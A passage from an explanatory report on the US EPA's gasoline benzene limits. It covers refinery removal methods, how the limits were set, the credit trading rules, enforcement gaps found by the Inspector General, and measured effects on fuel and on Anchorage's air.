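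So a refinery can remove nearly all the benzene from its main source and still have a substantial amount in its gasoline. Removal is cheap where the benzene is concentrated and the refinery can easily do without the surrounding molecules, but the cost rises quickly elsewhere.

### How location affects the choice

Alaska shows how much a refinery's options depend on where it is. Crude oil from Alaska's North Slope is rich in aromatics. One refiner told the EPA that the naphtha it distilled from this crude was about 3 percent benzene before any reforming, compared with as little as 0.3 percent from crudes low in aromatics. Despite this high benzene content, Alaskan refineries were poor candidates for extraction because they were too far from buyers. In the EPA's analysis, only refineries on the East and Gulf coasts had the necessary access to the chemical market. Saturation was therefore the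 practical way to cut benzene deeply in Alaska's gasoline, including the gasoline sold in Anchorage, where researchers later studied the rule's effect on the air.

The EPA's predictions show the same pattern. It expected 27 Gulf Coast refineries to make changes, 12 of them by extraction. In the western region that includes Alaska, it expected six refineries outside California to make changes, five by saturation and none by extraction. Methods also varied among other countries, according to a company that sells the technology. European refiners mostly combined rerouting with isomerization, Japanese refiners extracted much of their benzene for sale, and refiners in Australia and New Zealand used saturation.

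### What refiners planned in 2008

The rule required most refiners to report their plans each year before the limit took effect. The EPA's *Summary and Analysis of the 2008 Gasoline Benzene Pre-Compliance Reports* (2008) covers 110 refineries and excludes small refiners and gasoline for California. Refiners planned to install equipment to reduce benzene at 58 of these refineries. They planned no such equipment at 42, either because the refinery already met the standards or because they would use credits. They planned operational changes at six refineries, which may account for some of the remaining ten.

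The planned projects included:

- new reformate splitters at 16 refineries
- new saturation units at 15
- more capacity for splitting naphtha ahead of the reformer at 14
- new or improved isomerization units at 7
- new or improved extraction units at 7
- shipping benzene-rich reformate to another refinery for treatment at 7.

Some refineries appear more than once because, for example, a saturation unit generally needs a splitter. Refiners expected average benzene to fall from 1.05 vol% in 2007 to 0.59 vol% in 2015. Most had only begun early engineering, so these were still forecasts.

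The plans also bear on a disagreement about how refiners choose equipment. The EPA's *Costs of the Gasoline Benzene Standard and Other Control Options Considered* (2007) reports that Jacobs Engineering, a consulting firm that reviewed the agency's model, thought refiners would choose whatever required the least capital. The EPA disagreed because refiners removing sulfur had sometimes bought more expensive equipment than they needed. Its model assumed that refiners would minimize total cost per barrel of benzene removed, and it predicted 16 saturation projects, close to the 15 that refiners planned. The two groups of refineries were not identical, and some refiners may have needed saturation to meet the 1.3 limit without credits. Still, 15 saturation units are hard to explain if refiners cared only about minimizing capital spending.

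## How the limit was set, averaged and traded

With the processes available in 2007, American refiners could have met a range of benzene limits, at different costs. Gasoline averaged about 0.97 vol% benzene in March 2006, when the EPA proposed to lower the average to 0.62 vol%, as Nick Snow reported at the time in the Oil & Gas Journal. The agency kept that number in the final rule and added a second limit, which it had at first thought unnecessary.

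### Why 0.62

Reformulated gasoline had already averaged around 0.62 vol% benzene for several years, so the EPA knew that refiners could make gasoline at that level in large quantities. Its analysis found that the country's gasoline as a whole could reach the same level.

Most of the commenters who wanted a stricter limit asked for 0.52. They pointed out that some refineries were already well below 0.62, and argued that 0.52 would still cost less per gallon than the agency's earlier limit on sulfur, even though it would more than double the average cost. The EPA replied that costs varied widely around the average and would become very high at the worst-placed refineries. A stricter limit would also strain the credit market, because fewer refineries would have credits to sell and more would need to buy them. The agency ruled out an average of 0.50 on cost, because it would have required saturation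 or extraction at every refinery.

Several small refiners thought a limit of 0.62 vol% benzene was too strict, and one importer suggested 1.0 vol%. The EPA answered that no refinery had to reduce the benzene in its own gasoline to 0.62 vol%. The eight refineries that could not reach that level by treating reformate alone could buy credits for the difference.

The EPA's *Final Regulatory Impact Analysis*, the technical study behind the rule, estimates what the alternatives would have cost, in 2003 dollars. Refiners can trade credits in every row except the last.

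| Average limit | Limit on each refinery's own average | Resulting national average | Cost per gallon of gasoline | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 vol% | None | 0.50 vol% | 0.74 cents | $900 million |
| 0.60 vol% | 1.3 vol% | 0.60 vol% | 0.31 cents | $380 million |
| 0.62 vol% (final rule) | 1.3 vol% | 0.62 vol% | 0.27 cents | $330 million |
| 0.62 vol% (as proposed) | None | 0.62 vol% | 0.24 cents | $290 million |
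| 0.65 vol% | 1.3 vol% | 0.65 vol% | 0.21 cents | $250 million |
| 0.70 vol% | 1.3 vol% | 0.70 vol% | 0.16 cents | $190 million |
| None | 0.71 vol%, no trading | 0.62 vol% | 0.51 cents | $620 million |

These figures support the EPA's rejection of 0.50 better than its choice of 0.62. Going from 0.65 to 0.62 costs about $27 million a year for each hundredth of a point, and going from 0.62 to 0.60 costs about $25 million. Between 0.60 and 0.50, the cost doubles to about $52 million per hundredth. Costs therefore rise steeply somewhere below 0.60 but not between 0.62 and 0.60, so on cost alone the agency could probably have defended 0.60 as well.

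The EPA chose the exact limit, 0.62, partly for administrative convenience. Under a rule from 2001, each refinery had to keep its toxic emissions in line with its own past record, so the cleanest refineries faced the strictest requirements. Refiners disliked this, and the EPA agreed that it was inefficient. A 2005 energy law required the agency to update those individual records unless a new rule made reformulated gasoline clean enough overall. The agency said a limit of 0.62 would meet that condition and a looser one would not. It could also then replace several older requirements with one limit for both reformulated gasoline and conventional gasoline, the ordinary blend for the rest of the country.

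### The limit on each refinery's own average

Under the proposal, a refinery could have left the benzene in its gasoline unchanged forever and bought credits every year. The EPA expected few refineries to do so, because credits cost money. But state and local air agencies, health groups, four senators from the Northwest and about 1,000 private citizens wanted a guarantee, and asked in their comments for some upper limit. Many were worried about regions where benzene was already high.

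NPRA (2006), the refiners' national trade association, calculated from the EPA's figures that 41 percent of refineries outside California averaged 1.5 vol% or more in the summer of 2003. The share was 17 percent on the East Coast, 69 percent in the Rocky Mountains and 88 percent in the western region that includes Alaska.

A coalition of small refiners opposed an upper limit. It argued that several members would have to buy expensive equipment and that, by the EPA's own analysis, the country's total benzene would not fall further, because reductions would only move from one region to another. The coalition also claimed that the Clean Air Act required the agency to consider the cost to each refinery. If there had to be an upper limit, it wanted small refiners to be able to meet it with credits, perhaps at a discount or only with credits from their own region.

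In the final rule, the EPA agreed with supporters of an upper limit and added the 1.3 vol% maximum average standard, which refineries must meet without credits. It rejected the legal argument against the limit because the Act does not say how the agency must weigh costs. It also no longer trusted its own prediction that the limit would merely shift reductions between regions. The model behind that prediction assumed that all refineries knew one another's investment plans, and it filled gaps in confidential data with industry averages. The agency concluded that the predicted shifts were too small for such a model to predict reliably.

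The small refiners seem to have been right about the national total, though. In the EPA's estimates, the average is 0.62 with or without the upper limit, and the limit adds about $40 million a year in costs. If cancer risk rises in a straight line with exposure, as the agency assumed, moving exposure from one region to another doesn't change the expected number of leukemia cases either. The case for the 1.3 limit is therefore mostly about who bears the risk, with some added protection in case the model is wrong. Those benefits may well be worth $40 million a year.

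Fairness on cost was an argument against an upper limit. The *Final Regulatory Impact Analysis* estimates that the rule would cost an average of 0.15 cents a gallon on the East Coast and 1.11 cents in the western region outside California, where refineries were smaller and had no buyers for extracted benzene. The people with the most to gain from an upper limit thus lived near the refineries that would pay the most for it. Even with the limit, the agency expected gasoline from the Rocky Mountain and western refineries to average 0.78 vol% benzene, compared with 0.52 vol% on the East Coast.

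Nearly everyone who wanted a maximum average accepted 1.3, though one commenter asked for 0.78. A maximum of 1.1 would have raised the rule's total cost to 0.34 cents a gallon by forcing more refineries to install saturation units. A maximum of 1.5 would have lowered it to 0.25 cents but affected fewer refineries. The EPA also saw that some small refineries could comply more cheaply by installing only a splitter and selling the benzene-rich part of their reformate to a refinery with room under its own limit. They would in effect be trading benzene itself instead of credits.

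### Why there is no limit on every gallon

Some commenters wanted a limit that every gallon would have to meet. Reformulated gasoline already had one, also at 1.3 vol%, but the EPA refused to extend it to conventional gasoline.

Its main reason was that benzene varies a lot from batch to batch, even at refineries with a low average. If a saturation unit breaks down for a week, the refinery's gasoline will contain more benzene during that time. The refiner can make up for this later if the limit is an annual average, but a limit on every gallon might force it to stop making gasoline until the unit works again, or to keep benzene well below the limit all year. The existing limit for reformulated gasoline caused less trouble because a refiner could sell a batch that exceeded it as conventional gasoline, which would no longer be possible if both kinds had the same limit. NPRA agreed with the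 agency and warned that such a limit could close entire refineries.

Under the one narrow exception now in the eCFR, companies that import gasoline by rail or truck have to meet the 0.62 vol% limit in every gallon.

### How averaging and credits work

A refinery's average for the year is volume-weighted, which means that large batches count for more than small ones. If batch *i* has volume *Vᵢ* and benzene content *bᵢ*, the average is

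average = (V₁b₁ + V₂b₂ + …) / (V₁ + V₂ + …).

Suppose a refinery makes 300 million gallons at 0.50 vol% and 200 million gallons at 1.60 vol%. Its average is (300 × 0.50 + 200 × 1.60) / 500, or 0.94 vol%. The invented refinery in the earlier example reached the same figure by rerouting.

A credit is one gallon of benzene. The formula in the EPA's *Benzene Averaging, Banking, and Trading (ABT) Credit Data* is

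credits = (0.62 − actual vol%) / 100 × gallons of gasoline.

For the refinery above, this gives (0.62 − 0.94) / 100 × 500 million, or −1.6 million, so it is 1.6 million credits short. A larger refinery that makes 2 billion gallons at 0.54 vol%, the level that saturation or extraction achieved in the same example, earns (0.62 − 0.54) / 100 × 2 billion, or 1.6 million credits. If the first refinery buys these credits, both comply, and their combined 2.5 billion gallons average 0.62 vol%.

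The EPA calls the system averaging, banking and trading. A refinery can offset high-benzene batches with low-benzene ones over a year (averaging), save credits for later years (banking), and sell credits to another refiner or an importer anywhere in the country (trading).

Buying credits would not exempt the first refinery from the 1.3 limit, but at 0.94 it meets that limit anyway. The EPA gives the example of a refinery that averages 1.89 vol% in 2011 and 1.45 in 2012, and covers the whole excess over 0.62 with credits in both years. It must then bring its actual average for July 2012 to December 2013 down to 1.3 or less. If it gets down to 1.0, it can keep using credits to cover the remaining excess over 0.62.

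### Early credits

Refiners could earn credits from June 2007, three and a half years before the limit applied. To qualify, a refinery had to cut its average benzene level to a trigger point at least 10 percent below its 2004–2005 average, and the EPA then gave credit for the whole reduction. For instance, a refinery that went from 2.00 to 1.50 vol% in 2008 was below its trigger of 1.80 and earned credits on the full 0.50. On 500 million gallons, that would be 2.5 million credits, even though its gasoline still had more than twice the benzene that the coming limit allowed.

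Without the trigger, refineries would have earned credits in any year when their benzene happened to be low. The reduction also had to come from a real change in operations or equipment. Refiners often ship gasoline components from one refinery to another, which can make one refinery look cleaner and the other dirtier without removing any benzene. The agency gave no credit for this unless the receiving refinery treated the components. Importers could not earn early credits, since they had no equipment to build and could have collected credits just by rearranging their shipments.

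Early credits delayed the full effect of the limit and gave refiners extra time for their most expensive projects. In the *Final Regulatory Impact Analysis*, the EPA predicted that simple operating changes would lower average benzene from 1.00 to 0.81 vol% in 2007, and that modest investments would lower it to 0.74 in 2010. The limit of 0.62 took effect in 2011, but the EPA expected no further fall that year because refiners would use their saved credits. The average would fall to 0.73 in 2012 and reach 0.62 only in May 2015. Every early credit represented a gallon of benzene that a refiner had already kept out of gasoline, so under this forecast people would breathe less benzene before 2011, and more afterward, than they would have without early credits.

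### Expiry, deficits and exceptions

Large refiners had to use early credits for 2011, 2012 or 2013. The EPA got this three-year period by dividing the early credits it expected, about 662 million, by the 219 million it expected refiners to need each year. NPRA wanted the credits to lose value gradually over three more years instead of expiring, but the EPA kept the three-year limit.

Credits from 2011 onward expire after five years. Some refiners wanted credits with no expiry date, but the EPA has only five years to bring a case under the Clean Air Act, and it did not want refiners relying on credits too old for it to challenge. Concern about invalid credits also explains why only refiners and importers can own them and why a credit can change hands only twice. Brokers can arrange sales but cannot own credits, a restriction that dates from problems with trading during the removal of lead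 from gasoline. If a credit turns out to be invalid, both the seller and the buyer must recalculate their compliance, even if the buyer acted in good faith.

A refinery that ends the year short of credits can carry the deficit into the next year, but must then make up the shortfall and meet that year's limit as well. It can't run a deficit two years in a row, according to the current rules as reprinted by the compliance publisher J. J. Keller. The 1.3 limit has no such grace period.

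Small refiners got four extra years, until January 2015 for the 0.62 limit and July 2016 for the 1.3 limit. To qualify, a company could have at most 1,500 employees and a crude oil capacity of at most 155,000 barrels a day, counting its parent companies and their other subsidiaries. The EPA thought small companies would have more trouble raising money and competing for engineers. It also let credits last two years longer if a small refiner bought and used them, to give larger companies a reason to sell to small ones.

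Any refiner could ask for more time in cases of extreme hardship or after an unforeseeable event such as a fire. After such an event, it had to make up the extra pollution where practicable and pay the Treasury what it had saved by not complying, minus what it spent on making up the pollution. The agency argued that these exceptions made the rule stricter overall, because without them it would have had to set a looser limit that even the worst-placed refinery could afford. But it would not set a very strict limit on the assumption that many refineries would get waivers, because the limit would then no longer reflect what refiners could achieve.

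### What trading saved

People usually argue for trading because it moves the work to wherever it is cheapest. To estimate the savings, the EPA looked for a rule without trading that would produce equally clean gasoline. It found that if every refinery had to average 0.71 vol% or less on its own, the national average would again be 0.62, because the refineries already below 0.71 would stay there. That rule would cost 0.51 cents a gallon, compared with 0.27 cents for the final rule, which includes trading.

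Most of the difference comes from saturation. Without trading, more refineries would have to install saturation units, including small ones where the cost per gallon is high. With trading, the agency expected 52 refineries to stay above 0.62 and buy credits, and 50 to have credits to sell. Some sellers would spend almost nothing, or even make money, because they could sell the benzene they extracted.

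The EPA also estimated what refiners would spend while the rule took effect, from 2007 to 2015. Its estimate was $1.7 billion with no averaging, banking and trading program, $905 million with trading but no early credits, and $608 million with both trading and early credits.

These savings are probably somewhat too high, because the model assumed that refiners would trade freely and pick the cheapest set of projects for the whole country. Real companies keep their plans to themselves and may build extra equipment to be safe. The comparison with 0.71 is also imperfect, since two refineries could not have reached that level by treating reformate alone. Still, trading would have to work much worse than expected to lose its whole advantage over a rule that costs nearly twice as much.

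Both main industry groups supported trading, but NPRA warned that the EPA was predicting a very tight market and that it was unreasonable to assume every refiner would always find credits it could afford.

### The market since then

Benzene credits ran short in 2023 and 2024, according to *BZ Credits near 5 year high after 2023 blending* (2024), by Argus, a company that reports commodity prices. American exports of naphtha had fallen from 400,000–500,000 barrels a day before the pandemic to 100,000–200,000, and refiners and blenders put the surplus into gasoline. To make up for naphtha's low octane, they also added ethylbenzene, toluene and xylenes. The ethylbenzene in particular used up the available credits, presumably because it contained some benzene. Credits cost about $1.00 early in 2024 and as much as $1.90 that summer, their highest price since March 2021.

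At $1.90 per credit, the refinery in the example would pay about $3 million for its 1.6 million credits, or 0.6 cents per gallon of gasoline. This is more than twice the EPA's estimate of the rule's average cost, but that average includes many refineries that had to change little or nothing.

The credit price is better compared with the cost of removing one more gallon of benzene, since a refiner would remove the benzene rather than pay more than that for a credit. Lowering the limit from 0.65 to 0.62 removes 0.0003 gallons of benzene from each gallon of gasoline and costs 0.06 cents in the EPA's table, or about $2 per gallon of benzene. That figure is rough because the table's costs are rounded. Even the peak credit price in 2024 was slightly below it, and adjusting for inflation would widen the gap because the EPA's costs are in 2003 dollars. So credits were scarce in 2024 but no more expensive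 than the EPA's model would suggest. However, one trade report about one bad year is weak evidence about the market as a whole, and it doesn't show whether small refiners had more trouble buying credits than large ones.

The market still runs on much the same rules. Refiners record credits in an electronic system, and the EPA's *Fuels Averaging, Banking, and Trading (ABT) Credit Data* sorts banked credits by the year refiners earned them and the number of times they have been transferred.

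### Canada and Europe

Canada and the European Union designed their limits differently. Canada lets refiners and importers meet a yearly average, which the EPA put at 0.95 vol%, instead of the 1.0 vol% limit. Some American commenters cited Canada's experience to argue for an earlier start date. The EPA replied that a looser limit takes less time to meet.

Under the European ceiling of 1.0 vol%, a refiner cannot offset a bad batch with a good one or with credits, so it has to aim below the limit. If its batches vary by 0.2 vol% in either direction, it has to average 0.8 vol%. The ceiling applies to every legal tank of petrol. The American rule aims for a lower average across the country, but a driver there may buy gasoline with well above the average benzene content.

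Europe's ceiling also casts some doubt on the EPA's claim that any meaningful limit on every gallon would be too rigid for refiners, because European refiners have worked under one since 2000. But many American refineries started from 1.5 vol% or more. A ceiling of 1.0 vol% on every gallon would have required much larger cuts from them, and they could not have used credits to meet it.

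## How the limit was enforced and what it achieved

The EPA relies mainly on refineries' own figures to decide whether they meet the benzene limits. About 300 refineries and importers report to the agency, and several checks are supposed to keep their figures accurate. *Improved Data and EPA Oversight Are Needed to Assure Compliance* (2017), a review by the EPA's Office of Inspector General, found that these checks worked poorly in the first four years of the limit. Over the same period, the benzene in American gasoline fell about as much as the EPA had intended.

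### From a sample to a credit

To prove compliance, the company takes a sample from a batch, which is a quantity of gasoline with uniform properties. A laboratory typically measures the benzene with a gas chromatograph, which vaporizes the sample and carries it through a long, narrow tube. Different compounds take different times to get through, so the benzene comes out separately and a detector can measure how much there is.

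Such tests are quite repeatable. The Municipality of Anchorage's *Community Air Toxics Study* (2010) tested 24 pairs of duplicate samples from local gas stations, whose gasoline contained about 5 percent benzene. The results in each pair differed by less than 0.1 percentage points on average and by 0.32 at most. Random errors shrink further in a yearly average, which for some companies covers more than 200 batches. An instrument that always reads low would be a bigger problem, because averaging would not correct it.

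During the years the inspectors reviewed, the company had to turn its tests into a yearly result as follows:

1. It sent the EPA a report on every batch, with the volume and benzene content.
2. It calculated its average for the year and submitted an annual benzene report, which also covered credits and deficits. The owner or a responsible officer had to certify that the report was correct.
3. An auditor checked the company's credits, and the company sent the findings to the EPA. The auditor could be an outside accountant or the company's own internal auditor.
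4. The company reported any credits it bought or sold, on a separate form at first and in an electronic tracking system from May 2015.

An association that grew out of a joint effort by the oil industry and the EPA also tests samples from gas stations every year, but only in areas that use reformulated gasoline. This survey left out about 70 percent of the country's gasoline.

A company could try to avoid a bad result by not testing properly. To prevent this, the EPA requires a company that fails to meet the sampling or testing requirements to report a "presumed value" instead of a measurement, as *Public Data on Gasoline Fuel Quality Properties* explains. For sulfur, the presumed value is 339 parts per million, which is the same as the average for summer gasoline in 1990 and about 34 times the present limit on a refinery's average. A missing test therefore counts against a company far more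 than almost any real result would.

### What the inspectors found

The inspectors collected the batch reports and annual reports for 2011 through 2014, added up each facility's batches for each year, and compared the totals with the company's annual figures. They did not retest any gasoline.

The two did not match at 28 to 37 percent of facilities, depending on the year. These facilities produced or imported about half of the country's gasoline. Most of the differences were under 10 percent, but about 30 facilities a year had larger ones. In three of the four years, the combined errors made gasoline look cleaner than the batch reports did. Mismatches were more common in credit balances, which differed from the inspectors' calculations at 42 percent of facilities in 2014. The net effect of these errors was to give companies too many credits.

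Errors that favor the companies might suggest cheating, but they could also arise if companies look harder for mistakes when a result is bad for them. The EPA Office of Inspector General offered only innocent explanations, such as bad arithmetic or a company correcting one report and forgetting to correct the other.

The auditors should have caught many of these errors, but the rules required them only to recalculate the credits from the average and volume in the annual report, not to check either figure against the batches. If the average was wrong, the auditor would confirm the wrong number of credits. The EPA's rules for sulfur credits did require a comparison with the batches, so the agency knew how to write such a requirement.

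The inspectors read the audits of 13 facilities that seemed to have run a benzene deficit two years in a row, which the rule forbids. Only one of the auditors had reported the problem. In at least one case where an auditor did report consecutive deficits, the EPA's staff had not read the audit.

Based on the reports alone, 40 facilities appeared to have broken a limit. Thirty-four had exceeded the average standard without enough credits, five had exceeded the maximum average standard of 1.3 vol%, and one had done both. The table shows what the EPA's enforcement office had done about them by April 2016.

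| Status | Facilities |
|---|---|
| Never assessed for 2011–2014 | 11 |
| Assessed only before the year of the apparent violation | 5 |
| Same problem found, no enforcement yet | 15 |
| Same problem found, notice of violation issued | 1 |
| Reviewed and cleared | 8 |

The enforcement office attributed the eight cleared cases to reporting or data errors. It said it had too few staff to follow up on everything and prioritized the most serious violations across all the fuel rules. It also had no direct access to the companies' reports and had to request them from another EPA office.

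### How much benzene was at stake

The 16 facilities that the enforcement office had missed produced or imported 13 billion gallons of gasoline in the years in question, about 3 percent of the national total for 2011 through 2014. This volume is little guide to how far they exceeded the limit. Together they seemed to be short by 58 million credits, each worth a gallon of benzene. One facility accounted for 52 million of these, but its batch reports gave an average benzene content of over 50 vol%, which the EPA attributed to a reporting error.

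Without that facility, the shortfall is about 5.5 million gallons of benzene. Eleven of the facilities that the EPA already knew about were short by another 1.8 million. The country used roughly 450 billion gallons of gasoline over the four years, so the total works out to

7.3 million / 450 billion ≈ 0.0016 vol%.

Even if all of these suspected violations were real, they would have raised the national average by less than the rounding error in the limit. The four facilities that the EPA had found above 1.3 vol% were also very small. They averaged between 1.40 and 2.70 vol%, but accounted for only about half a million gallons in total.

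This calculation covers only violations revealed by companies' own reports. A company that made up its batch results would not have appeared among the 40. The pump survey gives some protection against false reports for reformulated gasoline, which averaged below 0.62 vol% benzene in 2013 and 2014. For the rest of the country, the main reassurance is that the test is simple and an inspector can repeat it, which may not be true of tests for AI capabilities.

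### What the EPA fixed

By June 2017, the EPA had done enough to close two of the ten recommendations made by its Office of Inspector General, both of which concerned the suspect facilities. It had started or finished assessments at 11 of the 16 facilities it had missed. Of the 15 it already knew about, it had investigated three and decided against enforcement, and had assigned seven to case officers or lawyers.

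The agency promised to act on three more recommendations that year, by tracking down missing reports and audits and giving the enforcement office direct access to company files. It agreed with the other five but gave no dates, citing "extremely constrained program resources." Those five included the most useful ones, which were to make auditors check the annual figures against the batches and to verify the figures that companies enter into the credit system.

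New reporting rules for gasoline took effect in 2021. The EPA also corrects its public credit figures, which it updated in July 2026, by subtracting credits that were invalid or based on the wrong volume.

### The national average

The EPA combines the batch reports into national averages. Average benzene content for the whole year fell from 0.89 vol% in 2010 to 0.58 in 2016, according to EPA's *All U.S. Gasoline (Except California)* (2017). The commonly quoted figures for those years, 0.92 and 0.60, cover summer gasoline only. The next table compares the full-year result with the EPA's forecast when it wrote the rule.

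| Year | Benzene, EPA's forecast | Benzene, actual | Ethanol | All aromatics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 0.81 vol% | 1.04 vol% | 4.0 vol% | 24.5 vol% |
| 2010 | 0.74 vol% | 0.89 vol% | 8.8 vol% | 21.2 vol% |
| 2011 | 0.74 vol% | 0.70 vol% | 8.8 vol% | 20.2 vol% |
| 2012 | 0.73 vol% | 0.63 vol% | 9.1 vol% | 19.6 vol% |
| 2016 | 0.62 vol% | 0.58 vol% | 9.6 vol% | 19.2 vol% |

Refiners at first cut benzene more slowly than the EPA expected, despite the early credits, and then cut it faster. By 2012 benzene was close to a level that the agency had not expected until 2015. The 2015 level was 0.58 vol%, close to the 0.59 vol% that refiners had forecast in their 2008 reports to the EPA.

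EPA's *Gasoline Properties Over Time* adjusts the results for conventional gasoline from 2006 on to allow for the ethanol that terminals add later, so its figures differ slightly from what the refineries measured. The inspectors' averages from the batch reports were 0.72 in 2011 and 0.61 in 2014, compared with 0.70 and 0.58 in the EPA's table. The adjustment may explain this gap, which is too small to change the comparison with the forecast.

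Two other changes could explain only part of the fall in benzene. Extra ethanol would have diluted the benzene by less than 0.01 points between 2010 and 2016, because nearly all the increase in ethanol came earlier. Refiners also made fewer aromatics of every kind, partly because ethanol supplied octane. But aromatics fell by only 9 percent, and if benzene had fallen by the same proportion, it would have dropped by about 0.08 points instead of 0.31.

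The timing also suggests that the rule lowered benzene levels. Average benzene stayed close to 1 vol% from 1997 to 2009, and its largest one-year drop came in 2011, when the limit took effect. The EPA found that benzene in conventional gasoline fell from about 1.15 to 0.60 vol%, nearly the same level as in reformulated gasoline. The rule had most of its effect on conventional gasoline, as expected, because reformulated gasoline already had much less benzene.

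The table ends in 2016. The EPA publishes averages for later years online, but the 2021 reporting rules changed how companies account for ethanol, so a drop that year would not necessarily mean refiners had removed more benzene.

A national average is also a poor guide to the gasoline at any one station. The EPA does not know exactly where each refinery's gasoline ends up and warns against using its data for local markets. In *Gasoline Composition in the U.S. from Three Datasets 1976-2017*, Weaver looked at samples from the pump. After the limit took effect, the median benzene content stayed below 0.54 vol% in the Houston area but was as high as about 0.73 vol% in the New York area. Individual samples varied much more, which the rule allows because it limits averages.

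### Before and after in Anchorage

The rule was meant to reduce the benzene that people breathe, and cleaner gasoline is only a step toward that. The health department in Anchorage, Alaska, used EPA grant money to measure benzene in both gasoline and air before and after the limit took effect. The results appear in the Municipality of Anchorage's *Assessment of the Impact of New EPA Limits on Benzene in Gasoline* (2015) and in a journal article by Yano, Morris and colleagues, *Impact of a new gasoline benzene regulation on ambient air pollutants* (2016).

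Anchorage was an unusually good place to look for an effect. Its gasoline contained over 4 vol% benzene, about four times the national average, and nearly all of that gasoline came from a single Tesoro refinery. The city has no refineries and little heavy industry, and it heats its buildings mostly with natural gas. The department estimated that engines produced 96 percent of local benzene emissions, and nearly all of those engines ran on gasoline. Cold starts and still winter air made the pollution worse. In 2008–2009, the city's air had more benzene than the air at 98 percent of monitoring sites in the United States.

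The department took air samples at one monitoring station in a residential neighborhood. Every sixth day, a steel canister filled with air over 24 hours, and a laboratory in North Carolina analyzed the contents. Another instrument measured carbon monoxide continuously. The department also bought regular and premium gasoline from the six largest retailers. The first round ran from October 2008 to October 2009. The second ran through 2013 and used nearly identical methods.

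Between the two rounds, Tesoro changed its refinery in stages. Anchorage Daily News (2011) reported that the company had already built a tower to separate out the compounds in crude oil that turn into benzene, and was planning further upgrades. About six months before the second round, Tesoro began making gasoline that met the 1.3 limit.

| | 2008–2009 | 2013 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benzene in gasoline | 4.16 vol% | 1.26 vol% | −70% |
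| Benzene in air | 0.99 ppb | 0.49 ppb | −51% |
| Ratio of benzene to carbon monoxide in air | 2.43 | 1.31 | −46% |
| Toluene in air | 1.68 ppb | 1.73 ppb | +3% |
| Xylenes in air | 0.77 ppb | 0.83 ppb | +8% |

Here ppb means parts per billion, and the ratio is parts per billion of benzene for each part per million of carbon monoxide.

The department used this ratio because benzene in the air could have fallen for reasons other than the limit. Cars had become cleaner since the first round, and 2013 was 1.2 °C warmer, which makes cold starts less polluting. Carbon monoxide comes largely from the same exhaust, and in the first round it rose and fell almost exactly in step with benzene. It fell by 13 percent between the two rounds, which suggests that other things had changed. If cleaner cars and warmer weather reduce both gases in proportion, the ratio stays the same, and only a change in the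 fuel should alter it. The department therefore attributed a fall of 46 percent to the benzene limit.

That reasoning assumes that the new gasoline had no effect on carbon monoxide, and that cleaner engines cut benzene and carbon monoxide equally. Benzene can also be compared with toluene, which comes from gasoline exhaust too and whose share of the fuel changed little. Toluene in the air rose slightly while carbon monoxide fell, and relative to toluene, benzene fell by about 52 percent. The estimate depends on which comparison is used, but both make it unlikely that weather or newer cars were the main cause.

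The department had also predicted this result, which is stronger evidence than an explanation made up afterward. Its 2010 study compared Anchorage with El Paso, Texas, and Calexico, California, two other cities with high carbon monoxide but less benzene in their gasoline. For the same level of carbon monoxide, El Paso had about three quarters as much benzene in its air as Anchorage, and Calexico about a third. From this pattern, the department expected benzene in Anchorage's air to fall by about half if the benzene content of its gasoline fell to 1.3 percent.

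### Why the air improved less than the fuel

Benzene in gasoline fell by 70 percent, but the ratio in the air fell by only 46 percent. The department suggested that this was because engines also form benzene from other aromatics, which stayed in the fuel.

Its figures allow a rough estimate of how much. Suppose that the ratio is the sum of a fixed amount and an amount proportional to the benzene in the fuel. Then each percentage point of benzene in the fuel adds

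(2.43 − 1.31) / (4.16 − 1.26) ≈ 0.39

to the ratio, and the fixed amount is 1.31 − 0.39 × 1.26, or about 0.82. On this assumption, about a third of the benzene in the air came from something other than benzene in the fuel before the change, and over 60 percent did afterward. Two measurements can't show whether the relationship really is a straight line, and the fixed amount would include wood smoke and other sources as well as engines.

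Still, the estimate fits the EPA's view that other aromatics produce about a twentieth as much benzene in exhaust as benzene does. Toluene, xylenes and ethylbenzene made up a little over a quarter of Anchorage's gasoline by volume, so they would have produced about as much benzene in exhaust as a benzene content of 1.3 vol%, which is roughly what was left in the fuel in 2013. Removing the rest of the benzene from the fuel would therefore leave at least half of the remaining benzene in the air.

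In 1996, California roughly halved the benzene allowed in its gasoline, and benzene emissions from cars fell by 54 percent, according to research cited in the department's 2010 study. California's new fuel also contained less of the other aromatics, which may be why emissions fell in proportion to the cut in benzene there but not in Anchorage.

### What one station can show

One station can show that the air in one neighborhood changed, but it can't give an average for the whole city. The air in other neighborhoods probably changed too, because similar gasoline was sold throughout Anchorage. The study had no comparison city where the fuel stayed the same, so it relied on carbon monoxide to rule out other causes.

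Anchorage is an even weaker guide to the size of the effect elsewhere. The benzene content of its gasoline fell by 2.9 percentage points, while the national average fell by 0.31 between 2010 and 2016. The smaller drop would be much harder to detect in the air, especially in a city with refineries or chemical plants.

Benzene levels in Anchorage's gasoline suggest that the 1.3 vol% limit mattered. They fell to 1.26 vol%, just under that limit and about twice the average standard of 0.62 vol%. If Tesoro could have complied using credits alone, it might have removed less benzene.

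The study also missed what may be the largest exposures, those inside homes with attached garages. According to the Municipality of Anchorage's *Special Studies*, concentrations of benzene and similar compounds in these homes were 2 to 50 times higher than outdoors in the mid-1990s. A later study of 50 homes found that large amounts of contaminated air moved from the garage into the living space. Cleaner gasoline should have helped these households most, since the vapor from a parked car or a gas can comes directly from the fuel. The city planned to measure indoor air before and after the limit but never completed the later measurements, so nobody has the data to confirm this.

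### Expected and measured health benefits

The EPA projected that the gasoline limit would cut benzene emissions by about 20,000 tons a year by 2030. It also projected that the whole 2007 rule would prevent 30 to 110 deaths a year from benzene-related cancer by then. The estimate of deaths prevented includes the effects of the rule's standards for vehicles and fuel cans, so only part of it is due to the gasoline limit.

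Even if the gasoline limit received all the credit, it would look fairly expensive. Its estimated cost of $330 million a year is $3 million to $11 million for each death prevented. The true cost per death would be higher, although the rule would also prevent some nonfatal illness.

These are all projections from a model of exposure and risk. Researchers have measured the fall in benzene in gasoline and, in Anchorage, in outdoor air, but a fall in leukemia would be nearly impossible to measure. Before the limit, the department put the lifetime cancer risk from breathing Anchorage's air at between 1 in 140,000 and 1 in 40,000, or two to seven cases over the lifetimes of the city's roughly 260,000 people. Halving the benzene would prevent perhaps one to three of those cases over some 70 years, and no study could distinguish that change from the leukemia that occurs anyway. The case for the health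 benefit therefore still rests on the studies of exposed workers and the straight-line assumption.

### Where the dirtier gasoline went

The EPA's averages leave out gasoline for export. Exports matter because companies can keep making fuel for other countries that they could not legally sell at home, as companies in Europe did for West Africa.

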